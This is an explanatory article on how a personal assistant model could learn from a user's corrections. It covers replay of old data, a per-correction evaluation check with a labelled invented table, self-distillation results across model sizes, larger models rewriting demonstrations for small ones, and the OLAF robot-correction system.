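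Nobody corrected the models between rounds in these experiments, whereas the student would presumably complain if the answers she got shrank to a few words. Restarting from the original weights is still a sensible precaution, but it erases every earlier correction, so the software has to retrain on those along with the new one.

Replaying old material helps even without a restart. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model trained on six sets of facts in sequence averaged 12.6 percent across all of them. Mixing earlier material into each round raised the average to 31.0 percent, about half of what training on everything at once could achieve. This method requires keeping the old training data, which is easy for a few dozen corrections.

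The software could also keep a readable summary of the student's preferences, which would let the student see that the system had turned "no tables" into a rule about everything. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) describes a method that keeps written hypotheses about the user's preferences and refines them as conversations accumulate. During self-distillation, both the model in training and its self-teacher receive these hypotheses, but only the self-teacher receives the user's next message.

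### A check to run after each correction

The student can adapt the conditions for model editing to personal corrections. For each correction, she saves the question that prompted it, ten similar questions where it should apply, and ten other questions where it shouldn't. The last group should include near misses, such as a question about the lab timetable, as well as unrelated requests. After each round of training, she tests the new correction on all three sets and repeats the ten similar questions for every earlier correction.

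The figures in this table are invented. Each row shows the results after training on one more correction.

| New correction | Original question fixed | Similar questions fixed | Other answers unaffected | Earlier corrections still followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shorter" | Yes | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | None to test |
| "No tables" | Yes | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | "Shorter": 8 of 10 |
| "Show the derivation" | Yes | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | "Shorter": 3 of 10; "No tables": 9 of 10 |

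The model answers the original question correctly every time, so checking only that question would miss both problems. In the second row, the "no tables" correction changed four answers that should have stayed the same. If the timetable is one of them, she can add it to the training data with its table intact.

In the third row, "shorter" has dropped from 8 to 3. She needs to check which answers got longer. If they are conceptual explanations, the new training has interfered with the old correction. If they are calculations, the two corrections conflict, and she has to decide which should take priority before any training can help.

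An average could hide this. *Making LoRA Identifiable* measures forgetting with backward transfer, which here would be the average change in the scores for earlier corrections since the model first learned them. "Shorter" has lost 50 points and "no tables" has lost none, so the average is −25 points, which looks like moderate forgetting of both.

Ten questions give only a rough measure. If the true success rate is 80 percent, scores of 7 or 9 are quite likely by chance, but a score of 3 is not. By the twelfth correction, repeating the ten similar questions for every correction means generating 120 answers. That would take about 80 minutes at 300 tokens per answer and the 7.3 tokens a second given earlier for a computer without a graphics card.

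## How small can the model be?

A smaller model would get through those 120 test answers faster and might fit on the physics student's phone, but it may not be able to use her corrections. The clearest measurements come from self-distillation, where a model that uses its context poorly is also a poor teacher for itself.

### When the self-teacher is too weak

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* found that self-distillation from worked demonstrations did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters but did better at larger sizes. The researchers also tested how well Qwen2.5-7B used the demonstrations to choose the right software tool for a request. The model succeeded on 42 percent of the requests without a demonstration and on all of them with the matching demonstration in its context. The researchers read 50 of its answers and found the reasoning sound in every one,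 so the model wasn't merely copying the result.

Smaller models in the same family do much worse as their own teachers. In *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with three Qwen2.5 models. The table shows percent accuracy on new questions. The last column shows results for their own method, described later.

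| Task and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation | Fine-tuning on a 7B model's rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, 0.5B | 56.8 | 38.5 | 63.7 |
| Chemistry, 1.5B | 64.9 | 53.6 | 67.1 |
| Chemistry, 3B | 68.8 | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| Tool use, 0.5B | 40.2 | 24.7 | 43.3 |
| Tool use, 1.5B | 57.7 | 51.5 | 61.9 |
| Tool use, 3B | 66.0 | 57.7 | 61.9 |

On chemistry, self-distillation trailed ordinary fine-tuning by 18 points in the smallest model, 11 in the middle one and 3 in the largest. The pattern on tool use was less regular, but the smallest model again lost the most. On medical questions, the smallest model scored 26.7 percent both before and after self-distillation, so it had gained nothing. (Ordinary fine-tuning was worse still there, and lowered its score to 16.0.)

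To find out why, Koh and colleagues had the small models rewrite the demonstrations in their own words. On tool use, the average accuracy of the rewrites fell to 60 percent, even though each model had been shown a correct answer. About 8 percent of the rewrites also left out the reasoning. Because the rewrites approximate what a self-teacher would train the model to write, a model trained to match that teacher learns these mistakes.

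Feedback on failed attempts follows a similar pattern. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8 percent on programming problems by learning from error messages and its own successful attempts, compared with 41.2 percent for GRPO, but the advantage was slight in the smallest Qwen3 models. The researchers also tried blending GRPO's scores with the self-teacher's signal:

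*A = λ A(GRPO) + (1 − λ) A(self-teacher)*

With *λ* = 0.9, the blend clearly beat pure self-distillation in the 0.6-billion-parameter model but was slightly worse in the 8-billion one. A weak self-teacher can therefore still contribute if most of the training signal comes from scores, but the student can offer only comments.

Some changes may also be too large for self-distillation at any of these sizes. In the experiments with demonstrations, it was hard to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning. "Show the derivation" could be a similarly large change if the model rarely writes derivations. "No tables" is a smaller change because most of the model's answers already have none.

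### Predicting the gain before training

If the self-teacher's advantage is what drives the training, measuring that advantage should show in advance how much a model will gain. He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, tested this with Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on programming problems. Before training, they measured each model's accuracy alone and its accuracy with feedback and a correct solution from another of its attempts in the context. They call the difference the gap. After 50 training steps, they measured how much the model had improved without any help. A straight line fitted the results closely:

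*gain = 1.508 × gap − 0.016*

Suppose a model solves 20 percent of problems alone and 30 percent with the extra material. The gap is 0.10, so the predicted gain is 1.508 × 0.10 − 0.016 = 0.135, and the trained model should solve about 33.5 percent. If the material raises its accuracy only to 22 percent, the predicted gain is 1.4 percentage points. If the gap is less than about 1 point, the formula predicts a small loss.

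A model can gain more than its teacher's initial advantage. One reason is that the self-teacher, which serves as the target, keeps improving during training. In the earlier experiments with Qwen3-8B, the trained model ended well above its self-teacher's initial accuracy. He and colleagues also used more random sampling to measure the initial advantage than to measure the gain, so the two numbers aren't quite comparable.

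The line accounts for 97.7 percent of the variation in the gains (*R²* = 0.977), but it was drawn by fitting two numbers to only four points. A second test gives better support. He and colleagues kept Qwen3-8B and varied what the self-teacher read. Across six kinds of context, from general programming advice to a full solution with feedback, the slope was almost the same, at 1.49. For Olmo-3-7B, however, the slope was only 0.66, so a gap of 10 points would predict a gain of 7 points instead of 13.5. The researchers left out their early runs with a 14-billion-parameter model because the results were inconclusive, so the formula has no support above 8 billion parameters.

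Training may still help even when the gap is zero. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* includes 19 hard programming questions that Qwen3-8B almost never solved after reading feedback on one failed attempt. Its success rate was zero on most and about 6 percent at best. Yet with continued training on the feedback from each new failure, the model eventually solved every question in at least one run. It needed about a fifth fewer attempts on average than simple repeated sampling. Feedback can evidently improve parts of an answer well before the whole answer is right.

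None of these experiments involved personal preferences, so the student can't use the formula's numbers, but she can still use the test. Before training anything, she could have a small model answer 20 of her old questions with and without "no tables" in its context, and compare how many tables it produces in each case.

### Larger models can have less to gain

The gap can also shrink as models get larger. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, tested competition mathematics with a self-teacher that read a reference solution. Self-distillation improved Qwen3-1.7B by 3.05 points, Qwen3-4B by 1.98 and Qwen3-8B by 0.14.

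They traced this to what the reference solution added. They cut off a model's attempts partway through and let it continue, either alone or with the solution in its context:

| Model and original attempt | Right answer, alone | Right answer, with the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, attempt had failed | 37% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, attempt had failed | 50% | 67% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, attempt had succeeded | 95% | 99% |
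| Qwen3-4B, attempt had succeeded | 97% | 99% |

The larger model corrected more of its failed attempts without help, so the solution helped it less. A larger model makes better use of guidance but often needs it less, so size can widen or narrow the gap. The first effect seems to have been stronger on chemistry demonstrations, and the second in this experiment.

Other results on mathematics don't match this one. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) tested a different form of self-distillation on the same three sizes of Qwen3 and reported a lead over GRPO of 3.9 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 3.7 at 4 billion and 6.0 at 8 billion. *SD-Search* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to look up information while answering. Its gains over an existing method shrank slowly as the models grew, from 2.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.9 at 14 billion.

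The results that differ most from those of Hossain and colleagues come from Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*. Both studies used the same three models and the same three mathematics competitions, and in both the self-teacher read a full solution. By the end of training, the 8-billion-parameter model had gained about 3.2 points in Tian, Liu and colleagues' study and 0.14 in Hossain and colleagues'. Tian, Liu and colleagues trained for twice as many steps, among other differences. A trend across sizes can thus depend heavily on the training recipe, and a single study of three or four models is weak evidence about size in general.

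### What a small self-teacher can use

Tian and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much detail the self-teacher needs. They trained an adapter for each model with one of five kinds of guidance. A full solution averaged 657 tokens. Three shorter hints named a method (39 tokens), described a way of looking at the problem (25) or gave only the problem's category (18). The fifth kind was just the final answer. The table shows average scores across the three competitions, using the best point in training for each.

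| Guidance for the self-teacher | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Named method | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Way of looking at the problem | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The smallest model did best with the full solution, and the larger two did better with short hints. Tian and colleagues suggest that a weaker self-teacher may need to see the steps because it can't work them out from a hint, while seeing the full solution may tie a stronger one too closely to that particular answer. But the differences are small, and when they repeated three of the conditions with different random seeds, the full solution's advantage in the smallest model nearly disappeared. Hints kept an average lead of 0.3 to 1.0 points in the larger models. A detailed correction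 is probably the safer choice for a very small model, though mostly because detailed messages also worked better in conversation.

Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, compared teachers for even smaller models without training any of them. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of writing token A next and a 50 percent chance of writing token B. After A, 80 percent of its attempts end in a right answer, and after B only 20 percent do. The ideal change to the model makes A more likely and B less likely. The researchers estimated these success rates by having the model finish its answer many times from the same point. Their alignment score is the cosine similarity between the ideal change and the change the teacher would cause. A teacher that gives A more than a 50 percent chance scores 1, and one that gives A less than that scores −1.

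The next table gives average scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and on the knowledge test MMLU.

| Teacher | 0.6B, BoolQ | 0.6B, MMLU | 1.7B, BoolQ | 1.7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, with its own correct solution | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Same model, with a summary of that solution | 0.041 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| Same model, with a 32B model's solution | 0.047 | 0.052 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
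| 8B model, no solution | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.053 | 0.014 |
| 14B model, no solution | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.017 |

Armandpour and colleagues conclude that a 0.6-billion-parameter model gets more useful guidance from itself, when shown a correct solution, than from a larger teacher whose reasoning is too unlike its own, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model can benefit from the larger teacher. Their results support this only loosely. The 0.6-billion model did just as well with a solution written by a 32-billion-parameter model, so the solution didn't have to be in its own style. For the 1.7-billion model, the larger teacher was better only on BoolQ, by 0.003, with margins of error around ten times as large. All the averages are also close to zero, because helpful and harmful guidance nearly cancel out.

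A firmer result is that guidance was better aligned when the model was heading for a wrong answer. On BoolQ, the smallest model's alignment averaged 0.044 on failed attempts and 0.011 on successful ones. This is encouraging because corrections usually follow a bad answer. Hossain and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that training only on attempts that ended correctly raised scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three sizes, and they argue that on failed attempts the self-teacher relies on a solution the model won't have later. These findings can both be right, since guidance can point towards the answer and still be impossible to learn without the missing information. A correction like "No tables" requires no hidden knowledge, so this objection should matter less for the student's corrections than for a mathematics solution.

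### Letting a larger model read the correction

If a model is too small to be its own teacher, a larger one can interpret the guidance for it. Koh and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. A somewhat larger model from the same family reads each question and demonstration, and rewrites the demonstration in its own words.
2. Software discards rewrites whose final answer is wrong.
3. The small model trains on the rest by ordinary fine-tuning.

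The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 63.7 percent on chemistry when a 7-billion-parameter model did the rewriting, 25 points more than with self-distillation. The method averaged 56.4 percent across four sets of tasks and three model sizes, compared with 52.2 percent for ordinary fine-tuning and 44.1 percent for self-distillation. The average score on 14 tests of existing abilities fell about 1 point from the original models' 42.8.

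The demonstration mattered more than the larger model's own knowledge. The small models scored about 20 points lower on average when trained on chemistry answers that the 7-billion-parameter model had written without seeing the demonstrations. Rewrites by the stronger Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B were more accurate on tool use than those by Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, but they led to lower average scores, 53.3 compared with 57.9 percent. Koh and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar wording. Text from Qwen3.5 and Gemma was less predictable to the small models, so learning it required bigger changes to their weights.

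Two other experiments suggest how large a model must be before it learns as much from itself as from a larger teacher. *Data-Efficient Autoregressive-to-Diffusion Language Models via On-Policy Distillation* (2026) converts ordinary language models into a type that doesn't write strictly one token after another. Its 0.6-billion-parameter model learned somewhat more from a 4-billion teacher than from itself, but its 4- and 8-billion models did at least as well with a teacher of their own size as with a 32-billion one. In *SD-Search*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 3.7 points from a 72-billion teacher and 2.5 from itself. A 7-billion model lost 0.3 points with the large teacher and gained about 2 from itself.

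These models went through training, so their results are stronger evidence than Armandpour and colleagues' alignment scores, which suggested the opposite for the smallest model. The training results place the change between about 1.5 and 4 billion parameters on these tasks. The change might occur at a smaller size in newer models.

The student could use this arrangement without sending her messages to a company. Qwen3-8B on her laptop could rewrite old answers to follow her corrections, and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on her phone could train on the rewritten answers. Koh and colleagues' second step would be harder to copy because most of her explanations have no final answer to check.

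### Controllers that can't read

This division of labour goes much further in robotics. The neural network that moves a robot arm can have a few million parameters, and it often takes only camera images and joint positions as input, so it can't process a correction like "move closer to the cup".

One approach is to train a controller in advance to use corrections given in language. Co-Reyes and colleagues did this in *Guiding Policies with Language via Meta-Learning* (2018), training a controller on many different tasks so that it could adapt quickly to a new one from an instruction and a series of corrections. In simulated navigation and object-moving tasks, it did substantially better than a controller that received only the instruction. Language models were later trained in a similar way on sessions with a teacher's hints. Both methods have the drawback that the model must learn to use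 corrections before the user gives any.

The alternative leaves the controller unable to read and has a large language model turn each correction into training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, built such a system, called OLAF, around a controller with about 19 million parameters, roughly a four-hundredth of the size of the student's assistant:

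1. The robot attempts a task. When it goes wrong, the user stops it and types a correction, such as "To pick up the tomato sauce, you should move to your left."
2. Software selects the last moments before the stop, because people usually take a second or two to notice a mistake.
3. GPT-4 receives the correction, the positions of the robot and the objects as numbers, and a list of simple movements, such as left, right, up or down. It chooses the movement that best fits the correction.
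4. Software adds that movement to the robot's original actions in the selected moments.
5. The controller trains on the altered recording together with its earlier data.

The controller learns to connect what the camera showed with what it should have done. It never receives the user's words, so "move left" doesn't become a rule for situations where the object is on the right. Correcting its actions from just before the stop also teaches it to avoid the mistake as well as recover from it.

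In simulation, the controller started with 50 human demonstrations per task, then trained on 100 further attempts. The table shows the percentage of successful trials.

| Training data | Moving a can | Threading | Nut on a rod | Coffee machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts as recorded | 73.6 | 53.3 | 41.0 | 16.0 | 46.0 |
| Altered by GPT-4, no correction | 81.3 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 55.4 |
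| Altered by GPT-4, short correction | 82.6 | 51.0 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 57.4 |
| Altered by GPT-4, detailed correction | 84.6 | 60.5 | 59.0 | 51.0 | 63.8 |

Detailed corrections raised the average by 17.8 points, but GPT-4 achieved more than half of that gain without the user's words, because it could often guess a better movement from the task and the positions of the objects. Short corrections, such as "Move closer to the cup", added only 2 points, while detailed ones that gave a direction added 8. As with the small language models, saying how to fix the problem helped much more than pointing it out.

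On a physical arm, a person also took over the controls after stopping the robot. OLAF raised successes from 12 to 25 of 34 trials on one task and from 18 to 24 on another, with a single training run for each. In simulation, language corrections added little once such physical corrections were available. Combining OLAF with the best existing method for learning from physical corrections improved success rates by at most 1.7 points.

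Using GPT-4 only for training kept the robot responsive, because the controller chose each movement in under a tenth of a second, while a call to GPT-4 took one to five seconds. But GPT-4 couldn't see the scene, so Liu and colleagues had to write a description of each task by hand and supply the positions of objects. These positions were exact in the simulator and estimated by a separate vision system for the real arm.
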